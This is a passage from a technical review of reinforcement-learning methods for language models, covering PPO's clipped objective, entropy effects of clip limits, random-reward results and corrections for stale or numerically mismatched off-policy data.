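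The ratio can also stay at 1 in runs labelled GRPO. Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman (2026), in *It's Not You, It's Clipping*, note that some implementations make a single pass over each batch by default, which turns GRPO into a plain policy-gradient method. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, compare two widely used training libraries, TRL and verl. TRL can repeat a batch but does not split it into minibatches, while verl can do both. A single pass therefore never triggers the clip in TRL but may do so in verl, because updates on the earlier minibatches change the policy before it reaches the later ones.

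They also found that repeating a batch was riskier than splitting it. With the clipped objective, using as many as eight minibatches per batch did not cause collapse by itself, but using about eight epochs did. The effects add up, since training with four epochs was stable on its own but could collapse when combined with more minibatches.

### The clipped objective

PPO replaces the plain surrogate with

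$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{old}}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

$\varepsilon$, often 0.2, sets the clip range. The clip function leaves $\rho_t$ unchanged inside this range and replaces it with the nearest endpoint outside. Inside the range, the gradient for a token is $\rho_t \hat A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Outside it, the form of the gradient depends on the sign of the advantage.

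| Advantage | Importance ratio | Term in the objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above $1+\varepsilon$ | $(1+\varepsilon)\hat A_t$ | Zero |
| Positive | Below $1-\varepsilon$ | $\rho_t \hat A_t$ | Active, but shrinks as the ratio falls |
| Negative | Below $1-\varepsilon$ | $(1-\varepsilon)\hat A_t$ | Zero |
| Negative | Above $1+\varepsilon$ | $\rho_t \hat A_t$ | Active, and grows with the ratio without a fixed limit |

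The gradient is zero only when the token's probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient is nonzero and can reverse the change. This happens because all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token also changes the probabilities of others. Taking the minimum makes the clipped objective a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, but not on the true expected reward.

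The unbounded case can produce very large updates. If a token with a negative advantage rises from a probability of 0.01 to 0.1, its ratio, which multiplies its score function, is 10. *Towards Better Training Signal* (Huang, Liu and Chen, 2026) therefore clips the product $\rho_t \hat A_t$ instead of the ratio. This removes the large update, but also the gradient that would bring the token's probability back down. In eight matched comparisons on mathematics problems, the method's best accuracy was 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points above PPO's and 0.6 to 1.5 points above GRPO's.

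The clip range limits relative changes in probability, so it allows much smaller absolute changes for rare tokens than for common ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the clip removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 past 0.012. For a token at 0.9 the limit would be 1.08, so the clip never applies, and the same is true of any token that starts above $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. If every batch raised a token's probability exactly to the limit, it would take 22 batches to go from 1 per cent to over 50 per cent. Raising the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.3 would reduce this to 15.

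### The 2017 ablation

Schulman and colleagues compared ways of restraining the surrogate on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds for each. They used small policy networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and scaled the scores so that a random policy received 0 and the best result on each task received 1.

| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clip or penalty | −0.39 |
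| Clip range 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clip range 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip range 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best setting | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best setting | 0.72 |

The adaptive penalty doubles its coefficient when the KL divergence exceeds 1.5 times a target and halves it when the divergence falls below the target divided by 1.5. Both penalties measure distance from the sampling policy.

Reusing data without clipping or a penalty clearly hurt performance, although the average score was negative because of a very poor result on one task, half cheetah. The evidence that clipping is better than a penalty is weaker. The best clipping setting beat the best penalty setting by 0.08, while changing the clip range from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the score by 0.12. Every variant used PPO's repeated updates, so the experiment does not show how a single step per batch would have performed.

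### Does the clip keep the policy close?

Clipping cannot guarantee that the policy stays within a trust region. All ratios are 1 at the first step on a batch, so the clip does not limit the size of that step. After a token's ratio leaves the clip range, the token's gradient may be zero, but updates for other tokens and Adam's running average of past gradients can still push the ratio further out. Çağatan and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues for the finding that clipping fails to bound the KL divergence.

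They also cite Logan Engstrom and colleagues' *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), which attributes more of PPO's performance to implementation details than to the clip. This weakens the 2017 comparison of PPO with TRPO and other complete systems, since differences in code could account for PPO's lead. The ablation is less vulnerable to this criticism because it changed only the objective.

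Convergence proofs from 2026 offer a different explanation of why PPO works. Döring and colleagues set aside the link with TRPO and treat PPO as ordinary policy gradient with extra, biased steps. They prove that the bias is at most a constant $R$ times the distance between the current weights and those of the sampling policy. When the program can compute gradients exactly, this gives

$$\min \|\nabla_\theta J\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta\, C K} + \frac{1}{6}\,\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1)\, R^2 G^2$$

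The minimum is over all steps in the run. $C$ is the number of batches, $K$ the number of steps per batch and $\eta$ the learning rate. $\Delta_0$ is the initial gap to the best possible expected reward, and $G$ is another constant of the problem. In the first term, reused steps count the same as fresh ones. The second term is the error from the bias of reused steps, which is zero when $K = 1$. Going from four steps per batch to eight halves the first term but makes the second five times as large. Reuse therefore helps most when the learning rate is small, because the extra steps make up for slow progress without moving the policy far.

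With sampled gradients, the bound also contains terms for batch noise and critic error that further training does not remove. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a smooth policy and an advantage estimator with limited bias. It leaves out the KL penalty and sets a token's gradient to zero whenever its ratio leaves the range, regardless of the advantage's sign. Real PPO takes the sign into account, so the result does not cover the unbounded case. Döring and colleagues describe the constants as huge and the result as an aid to understanding rather than a practical guide.

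*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clip's dependence on the advantage and analyses a critic that learns alongside the policy. It shows that the policy gradient and the critic's error both become small, up to a residual error, if the critic learns fast enough relative to the policy. However, the proof assumes that the KL divergence from the sampling policy stays within a budget $\kappa$ throughout each iteration, so it does not show that the clip keeps the two policies close, as it is meant to.

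One part of the residual error is proportional to $\kappa(1 + 1/\varepsilon)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the KL budget and $\varepsilon$ is the clip range. Narrowing the clip range from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the squared factor from 36 to 121, so the bound gets worse unless the KL budget shrinks too. Another part grows with the square of the largest possible importance ratio. The proof bounds that ratio using the smallest probability of any relevant token. If all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary are relevant, that probability is at most 1/50,000, and the squared bound is at least 2.5 billion. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are conservative and that the theorem does not cover unrestricted neural-network training. Both proofs also concern steps at which the gradient is small, and the policy at such a step may be far from the best one.

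### The two limits and entropy

In language models, the clip also affects how varied the output is. This variety is usually measured by the entropy of the next token, $-\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often causes entropy collapse, in which the policy becomes almost deterministic and stops producing new solutions.

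DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, counters this by setting separate lower and upper limits on the ratio, $1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}}$ and $1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}}$, with $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}}$ larger than $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}}$. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain why this works and also examine the lower limit.

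The proposed explanation depends on how often a language model gives most of the probability to one token. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave its top token a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 per cent of the positions in its solutions to school mathematics problems. After 360 training steps, it did so at 92 per cent. The probability ratio for such a token cannot reach an upper limit of 1.2, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The upper limit therefore mainly stops rare tokens from gaining probability, which lowers entropy, while the lower limit mainly stops them from losing more probability, which raises entropy.

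Random rewards isolate this effect. If the reward has nothing to do with the text, positive and negative advantages are equally likely for every token, and without a clip the average gradient is zero. With the clip, a positive advantage contributes nothing when a token's ratio is 1.5, but a negative one still lowers the token's probability, so on average the token is pushed down. At a ratio of 0.5, only positive advantages count, and the token is pushed up. In experiments with limits set 0.2 above and below 1, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell. Entropy did not drift this way in a model with random initial weights, which spreads its probability almost evenly.

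The proofs assume separate parameters for every partial text and cover only small steps, so Park and colleagues also tested a real model. After one update to Qwen2.5-3B, they made several copies of the model and its AdamW state, then gave each copy the same second update with a different clip. Adding the lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.0005, and adding the upper limit alone lowered it by 0.0016.

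They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with real rewards and averaged the results on four mathematics benchmarks over three runs. Pass@32 is the percentage of problems that the model solves at least once in 32 attempts, and mean@32 is its average accuracy over those attempts.

| Limits | Pass@32 | Mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.2 | 53.5 | 38.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 | 35.6 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 | 38.2 |

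Removing the upper limit let the model solve a wider range of problems but hardly changed its average accuracy. Similarly, across 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model, entropy was strongly correlated with pass@32 but not clearly with mean@32. Training without the upper limit may also be less reliable. On the MATH500 benchmark, the standard deviation of mean accuracy across the three runs was 11 points without it and 2 points with both limits. The clip is only one cause of entropy collapse, because entropy fell during training on real rewards even without the upper limit. Park and colleagues attribute this fall to the suppression of wrong reasoning.

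### Learning from random rewards

The entropy effect is relevant to a 2025 result. Park and colleagues report that Rulin Shao and colleagues trained models on random rewards and found clear improvements in Qwen models but little or none in Llama and Olmo models. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from the training procedure or from abilities the model already had.

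Park and colleagues argue that the clip's main effect is to reduce entropy. In their experiments, training with random rewards lowered entropy in all three model families. The clip made each model's most likely answers even more likely, which helps if those answers tend to be correct.

This explains how a model can change without informative rewards, but not why the model families differ. If entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models but only Qwen improved much, lower entropy is not enough to raise accuracy. The models probably differ in how often their most likely line of reasoning is right. Experiments on reward quality should include a random-reward run with the same clip settings, since a higher score on a Qwen model does not prove that it learned anything from the reward.

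### Softer limits and clip-free penalties

*Clipping Bottleneck* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, questions how abruptly the clip takes effect. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage contributes its full gradient at a ratio of 1.19 and none at 1.21. The team's method multiplies each clipped token's ratio by a random number close to 1. If the result falls inside the clipping range, the token contributes to the gradient; otherwise it stays clipped.

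In diagnostic experiments with DAPO, training collapsed when random noise changed which tokens the clip removed, but noise in the size of the advantages had little effect. Recovering some of the tokens just outside the clipping range raised peak accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 37 to about 40 per cent. Each result comes from three runs, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gain is roughly one more problem solved.

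Dwyer and colleagues remove the clip and replace the ratio with $(1-\alpha)\rho_t + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is typically between 0.1 and 0.4. They describe this as a soft trust region because it pulls every ratio towards 1. But the added $\alpha$ does not depend on the weights, so the gradient is $(1-\alpha)$ times that of the unclipped surrogate. Under SGD this is the same as lowering the learning rate, and Adam largely cancels the factor. They deny that the method is equivalent to scaling the learning rate, but their own gradient formula implies that it is. With this method, Qwen2-Math-1.5B reached 79.9 per cent on the GSM8K benchmark and 59.6 per cent on MATH, beating the clipped version. This suggests that some language-model runs do not need the clip, more than it suggests that the method restrains updates in a new way.

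Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO), from Çağatan and colleagues, does add a restraint. It replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty:

$$L^{\mathrm{CFPO}} = \rho_t \hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\varepsilon}\,(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

With an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the slope of the penalized objective with respect to the ratio is 1 at the start, 0.5 at a ratio of 1.1 and zero at 1.2. At 1.4 it is −1, which pushes the token's probability back down, whereas PPO's slope there is zero. The penalty also slows increases for tokens that are too likely at the start for their ratio to reach 1.2, where PPO would clip it. For example, a token whose probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99 has a ratio of 1.1, so its slope halves.

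Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training with GRPO collapsed at eight epochs per batch for the two smaller models and at 16 for the largest. CFPO was stable at eight epochs for all three but broke down at 16 for the smallest and largest. CFPO's reward rose more slowly at first, and final accuracy was similar on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, GSM8K, CFPO did worse than GRPO with the smallest and largest models, which under CFPO more often left answers unfinished or wrote in the wrong language.

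They also tested CFPO in RLHF on Llama-3 8B, using leave-one-out advantages for both the clipped and the clip-free version.

| Benchmark | Before RLHF | Clipped | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Six general-capability tests, average | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

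The clipped policy's answers grew longer during training, which helps explain why its score fell so much after the length adjustment. CFPO kept answer length stable and preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. But its updates were smaller, and both runs used hyperparameters that Çağatan and colleagues took from an existing library without retuning. A clipped run with a lower learning rate might show the same benefits, so a fairer comparison would match the two policies by their KL divergence from the starting model.

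## Training on completions the current model did not produce

PPO deliberately takes several steps on each batch, which makes the data off-policy. Large training systems often train on off-policy completions even when they use each one only once, because one program generates the completions and another updates the weights. The two programs may hold different versions of the model, and even with the same version they compute slightly different probabilities.

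### Old weights and different numerics

Developers generate completions with an inference engine (fast text-generation software such as vLLM) and compute gradients with separate training software. If the two take turns, the trainer waits for the engine to finish the longest completion in the batch, and then the engine waits for the trainer. Asynchronous systems run both at once, so the engine generates completions with old weights, and the trainer may have updated the policy several times before it uses a completion.

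Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, divide this staleness into updates made while the engine is writing a completion and updates made while the finished completion waits in a queue. When they trained Qwen3-8B with different limits on staleness, looser limits slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of eight updates. Their method discards surplus completions when the queue grows too long, and it matched synchronous training with 47 per cent less GPU time. An Apple system described in *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accepts much older data. Its engines usually load new weights every 16 updates, and its trainer accepts completions up to 32 versions old.

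Different numerics are a separate cause. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it to 2. An inference engine produces one token at a time, while a trainer processes the whole text in parallel, so they add the same numbers in different orders. Zhou and colleagues found importance ratios different from 1 even when both programs had the same weights. The gap widens if the engine is quantised, meaning it stores weights or intermediate results at lower precision to save memory and time.

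For a single token, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes exactly:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu} = \underbrace{\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}} - \log \mu}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability that the engine assigned to the token, and $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is the probability that the trainer computes with the engine's weights. Suppose the engine assigned a token a probability of 0.100, the trainer computes 0.102 with the same weights, and after ten updates the policy assigns it 0.153. The importance ratio is 1.53, which is the product of a factor of 1.5 from learning and a factor of 1.02 from numerical differences between the engine and the trainer.

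### Why a baseline is no longer neutral

A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the score function averages to zero over completions sampled from the current policy. This average is generally nonzero when the completions come from a different policy. In the two-completion example, the rewards are 11 for A and 10 for B, and the true gradient is 0.16. Suppose the engine generates A and B equally often, while the current policy still gives A a probability of 0.8. The importance ratios are then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B.

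| Baseline | Importance ratios | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 2.2 | −8 | −2.9 |
| 10.8 | No | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| None | Yes | 3.52 | −3.2 | 0.16 |
| 10.8 | Yes | 0.064 | 0.256 | 0.16 |

Without importance ratios, a baseline of 10.8 gives an update in the right direction but twice as large as it should be. The ratios restore the true gradient with or without a baseline, so the baseline affects only the variance.

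The average score function over the engine's completions is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times (-0.8) = -0.3$, so each unit of baseline adds 0.3 to the expected update. In general, with $S$ for the score function,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r - b)\,S\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[r] - b\big)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[S] + \mathrm{Cov}_\mu(r, S)$$

Marek and Ryabinin call the first term the drift and the second term the signal. In the example, the signal is 0.25. The engine's completions have an average reward of 10.5, so the drift is −3.15 without a baseline and 0.09 with a baseline of 10.8.

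Drift acts along $\mathbb{E}_\mu[S]$, the direction in which supervised fine-tuning on the engine's completions would move the policy. When those completions earn more than the baseline on average, drift moves the policy towards imitating the engine, regardless of which completions were good. When they earn less, it moves the policy away.

Subtracting a group mean makes the advantages for a prompt sum to zero, but it does not remove this effect from long completions. The expected advantage is still positive after a promising first half and negative after a mistake, so there is still drift at those points. A critic that correctly predicted the engine's expected reward from every partial completion would cancel it.

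### Off-policy REINFORCE

Off-policy, the baseline also affects where training ends. If the engine never changes and the baseline is below every reward, REINFORCE without importance ratios is weighted supervised fine-tuning, and its best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x, y) - b\big)$$

In the example, this gives A a probability of 0.52 with no baseline and 0.67 with a baseline of 9. With a baseline of 10, B has zero weight and A's probability approaches 1. A lower baseline therefore keeps the policy closer to the engine.

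Raising the baseline further can also promote completions that the engine never produces. Suppose C is a third completion of this kind and each completion has its own logit. The expected update to C's logit is then $\pi_\theta(C)\,(b - \mathbb{E}_\mu[r])$. Once the baseline exceeds the engine's average reward, C becomes more likely relative to the sampled answers as a group, even if it is gibberish. Lowering the probability of bad samples frees probability for other completions, and the data contains no information about which of them should receive it.

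In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Charles Arnal and colleagues proved that off-policy REINFORCE improves the policy if the baseline stays below the expected reward. They concluded that off-policy training should rely more on good completions than on bad ones.

TOPR (Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE), which Nicolas Le Roux and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds a similar asymmetry into the weights. Completions with a positive advantage keep a weight of 1, while those with a negative advantage get their importance ratio as a weight, capped at 1. Once the policy has made a bad answer a hundred times less likely, that answer's weight is only 0.01, so training barely pushes it down any further. In the example with a baseline of 10.8, TOPR's expected update is 0.148, close to the true 0.16. The remaining bias comes from A, which TOPR leaves uncorrected. Without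 a baseline, both rewards are positive, so TOPR would still give −2.9.

Marek and Ryabinin found that favouring good completions can also destabilise training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. When the engine's weights stayed fixed, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When they instead copied the trainer's weights to the engine after every step, with a small constant error added, rewards of 1 and 0 were the least stable choice and group-centred rewards the most stable.

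The proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which drift pulls the policy towards a slightly wrong copy of itself, the engine receives a slightly wrong copy of the result, and the error grows with each round. If the engine's weights stay fixed, the policy can at worst learn to imitate the engine. Whether to favour positive rewards therefore depends on how often the engine receives new weights.

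### The corrections compared

Weighting each completion by an importance ratio for the whole completion makes the gradient estimate unbiased, provided that the engine can produce everything the policy can, but the estimate can have high variance. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative, is the batch size divided by the average squared ratio. If the squared ratio of each token averages 1.01 and the tokens are independent, the average for a 500-token completion is $1.01^{500} \approx 145$. A batch of 512 completions then has an effective sample size of about 3.5.

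| Correction | Weight on a token's score function, besides the advantage | Remaining bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-completion ratio | Product of all token ratios | None | Can grow exponentially with length |
| Per-token ratio | Ratio of that token | Text before and after the token still follows the engine | High if rare tokens have large ratios |
| CISPO | Token ratio with an upper limit | As above, plus too little weight on capped tokens | Limited by the cap |
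| GSPO | Geometric mean of the completion's token ratios, with a clip | Weakens the full correction and drops some completions | Low |
| TOPR | 1 for good completions; full ratio, at most 1, for bad ones | Good completions keep the engine's frequencies | Weights never exceed 1 |
| Score centering | 1, after subtracting the engine's average score | Reward differences still follow the engine's probabilities | No ratios to inflate it |

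A per-token ratio does not correct for the text before the token or the continuation that determined the reward, both of which the old model generated. For example, a difficult proof strategy might have earned low rewards because the old model could not carry it out, even though the current model can.

CISPO, from MiniMax's 2025 report on its M1 model, limits the token ratio and uses the limited ratio as a fixed weight on the REINFORCE gradient. For a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 3, PPO's gradient is zero, while CISPO with a limit of 2 gives the gradient a weight of 2. Zhou and colleagues classify update rules by whether they differentiate $\log \pi_\theta$, as CISPO does, or the ratio itself, as PPO does. The two gradients are identical for tokens where neither rule's limit applies.

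GSPO, which Chujie Zheng and colleagues at Qwen proposed in 2025, computes one ratio for the completion and takes its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

It then applies PPO's clip to $s$ within a very narrow range, which was 0.9997 to 1.0004 in Marek and Ryabinin's comparison. For a 500-token completion, this allows a full-completion ratio between about 0.86 and 1.22. The clip keeps or drops all the tokens of a completion together. Taking the root keeps the weights close to 1 but makes the correction inexact, since a completion that has become 20 per cent more likely receives a weight of only about 1.0004.

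*GIPO* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the ratio $\rho$ by $\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho / \sigma)^2\big)$ instead of imposing a hard limit. This factor is 1 at $\rho = 1$ and falls smoothly on either side. With $\sigma = 1$, a ratio of 2 becomes a weight of 1.57 and a ratio of 10 becomes 0.71. A larger $\sigma$ lowers the bias and raises the variance. The paper tests the method on simulated control and robotics, so its value for text is unknown.

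Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced, removes drift without using ratios. Before multiplying by the advantage, the program subtracts the engine's average score from the sampled token's score:

$$\tilde S_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \sum_v \mu(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the two-completion example, centering changes the scores from 0.2 and −0.8 to 0.5 and −0.5. The expected update is then 0.25 with any baseline, but the true value is 0.16. The error remains because the signal term still depends on how often the engine writes each answer. A capped ratio corrects part of this error, but capping brings some drift back, so the program then has to subtract the average of the weighted scores.

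The sum runs over the engine's whole vocabulary, and storing every probability for a batch of 1,024 completions of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer's probabilities. In their tests, this matched exact centering and added less than 1 per cent to the training time.

Marek and Ryabinin also trained the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics, running the engine at progressively lower numerical precision. At 8-bit precision, uncorrected policy gradient was stable and reached 58 per cent training accuracy. When the engine's stored context used 4-bit floating-point numbers, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52 per cent and capped token ratios reached 51. With 8-bit integers for the model and 4-bit integers for the context, score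 centering reached 30 per cent, capped ratios 12, and every other method less than 5. Most of the other methods were run only once, and the severe quantisation was chosen to make differences appear quickly. The results support score centering more for a badly mismatched engine than for an ordinary 8-bit one.

### Lag and numerical error need different corrections

Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps, with three runs per setting. The quantised engine used 8-bit numbers and received new weights after every step. The stale engine ran at the trainer's precision, but its weights were scheduled to update only every 64 steps, so it used the initial model throughout. Their "importance sampling" uses a per-token ratio capped at 2, as in CISPO. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

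| Correction | Quantised engine | Stale engine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, uncorrected | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| PPO | 26.2 | 0.0 | Not run |
| Importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Importance sampling with centering | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

On-policy training reached 46.5 per cent accuracy, up from 8.2 per cent for the initial model. Score centering recovered the full on-policy accuracy with a quantised engine, but only about a tenth of the gain with a stale one. Small gaps in the table may be noise, because the test had only 64 problems with eight attempts each. Two methods scored six points higher with both quantisation and staleness than with staleness alone, and it is hard to see why quantisation would help.

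Li, Zhou and Lan attribute the difference between the two engines to how the error develops. Numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token, measured in natural logarithms, throughout training, so it biased each update by about the same amount. Policy lag comes from the updates themselves. Write $\Delta_k$ for the change in the weights since the engine last received them, $\eta$ for the learning rate, $g_k$ for the on-policy gradient and $b_k$ for the bias that the correction leaves:

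$$\Delta_{k+1} = \Delta_k + \eta\,(g_k + b_k), \qquad b_k \approx -M \Delta_k$$

The matrix $M$ depends on the correction. Along some directions, the bias points in the same direction as the movement that caused it, so the next step goes further and the bias grows again. Under score centering, the measured bias rose in proportion to the movement and reached 2.5 times the gradient noise by step 40. Importance sampling kept the bias within the noise.

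Importance sampling stops working once a few large ratios dominate the batch. On Qwen3-1.7B with a stale engine, the effective sample size fell below half the batch at step 11. The policy diverged from the on-policy runs from that step, and by step 40 its accuracy was 0.5 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent for the untrained model.

Li, Zhou and Lan therefore propose the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC). It applies score centering to the numerical error and PPO's clip to the lag. It also sends new weights to the engine when the effective sample size falls below half. On Qwen3-1.7B, DLC refreshed the engine once in 40 steps and scored 51.9 per cent, compared with 57.6 for on-policy training. Importance sampling with the same refresh rule averaged 36.6, because one of its three runs collapsed. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, DLC scored 31.7, no better than importance sampling with centering.

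A DLC step took 113 seconds in this test, compared with 50 for on-policy training, partly because the implementation did an unnecessary computation. Copying the weights after every step took only 1.2 seconds. The stale engine produced lag under controlled conditions but did not reproduce the time savings that can come from overlapping generation and training.

A more realistic test refreshed the engine after every step and allowed completions to be up to four versions old. With Qwen3-1.7B and one run per method, uncorrected policy gradient scored zero, M2PO 23.8, importance sampling 52.9, DLC 55.9 and on-policy training 56.8. M2PO is designed for stale data and leaves out tokens to limit the spread of the ratios, but it ended below the 33.4 that the model scored before this training. The choice of correction therefore mattered even at this modest lag.

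When the lag is longer, score centering also benefits from a limit on how far the policy moves. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the engine's version of the model. Unlike the reference model in RLHF, that version changes whenever the engine receives new weights. On Countdown with the longest interval between these updates, the penalty and capped ratios together raised the final reward by about 65 percentage points over score centering alone.

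The experiments also included six tasks in which an agent acts over many turns, with three runs each. Adding the penalty to score centering with capped ratios raised the task score from 52.2 to 74.8 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 12.3 to 14.0 on AppWorld, where the agent operates everyday apps. Capped ratios alone scored zero on both. The evidence that the penalty helps is strongest in comparisons with other forms of centering, because a version of PPO that also corrected for old weights matched it on WebShop.

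Bai and colleagues disagree with Marek and Ryabinin about the 128-token shortcut. In their experiments, estimating the average score from random draws always beat using the 128 most likely tokens, although the mathematics comparisons had only one run per method. Neither study explains the difference. *s³* (2026), a paper on training cooperating agents, combines score centering with IcePop, which drops tokens with extreme ratios, and allows a lag of up to four updates.

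### Why PPO survived staleness in one study and failed in another

Two groups used PPO to train Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, with inference engines that received new weights only every 64 steps. PPO still worked in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments but scored zero in Li, Zhou and Lan's. The main difference between the setups is which policy is in the denominator of PPO's probability ratio.

Marek and Ryabinin used the probabilities the engine recorded during generation as the ratio's denominator. Li, Zhou and Lan used the trainer's probabilities from just before each batch. Suppose a token with a negative advantage had a probability of 0.10 when the engine generated it, 0.05 before the current batch and 0.049 after one update. Its ratio is 0.49 if the denominator is the engine's probability, so the clip stops training from pushing the token's probability down further. With the trainer's probability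 from before the batch, the ratio is 0.98 and training can keep lowering it. Because this second denominator changes with every batch, the policy can drift far from the engine's while the ratio stays within the clip range.

When training takes one step per batch, the clip has no effect if the ratio's denominator is the policy just before the step. Marek and Ryabinin took one step per batch, but their ratios already differed from 1 at that step, so the clip could still have an effect.

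In Li, Zhou and Lan's runs, the other denominator helped little with lag. They measured the KL divergence between each trained policy and an on-policy one, as a multiple of the divergence between two independent on-policy runs. With the stale engine, this multiple was 699 for PPO and 534 for PPO without the clip. The clip did help with the quantised engine, where PPO scored 26.2 per cent with it and zero without it. The clip limited the damage from taking four updates per batch, but PPO did no better than uncorrected policy gradient with one update per batch.

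The explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it in isolation. Li, Zhou and Lan did not run PPO with a ratio whose denominator comes from the engine's weights. DLC uses that ratio, but it also centres the scores and can refresh the engine. The two studies also differ in the number of updates per batch.

Their account of quantisation fits Marek and Ryabinin's runs less well. They argue that PPO fails with quantisation because the ratio does not include the numerical error, but Marek and Ryabinin used the engine's recorded probabilities, so their ratio did include it. Marek and Ryabinin's explanation is more convincing for those runs. They argue that the clip suits ratios that change because the policy has learned something, but rounding errors can push a ratio past the limit even when the policy has learned nothing.

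### How stale the data can be

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, trained on far older data. Their method, μ-GRPO, generates a large batch, divides it into 1,024 minibatches and makes one update on each before generating again. It uses each completion once, but the last minibatch is 1,023 updates old when training reaches it. A run of 4,096 updates needs four rounds of generation, compared with 1,024 for standard GRPO with four updates per round.

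The usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 was too narrow for training on completions from an earlier version of the model. As the policy moved away from that version, the clip removed the gradients of more and more tokens, and accuracy levelled off. A range of 0 to 5 restored fast early learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but training later collapsed. Before the collapse, tokens from low-scoring completions had become far less likely than when the model generated them.

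To find the harmful updates, Tian, Xie and Wei looked for tokens with a negative advantage and a tiny ratio, for example below 0.0001. Training still collapsed when they removed only those tokens, but not when they removed the tokens that came after the first one, even if they kept the tiny-ratio tokens themselves.

The reason is that per-token ratios are biased. Suppose the policy has made one token 10,000 times less likely, and a later token in the same completion has a ratio of 0.9. The current policy would almost never produce the text that leads to the later token. If the other ratios are close to 1, an exact correction would give the later token a weight of about 0.00009, but the per-token rule gives it 0.9. Training then keeps changing how the model continues text it would hardly ever write, and those changes affect the rest of its behaviour through the shared weights.

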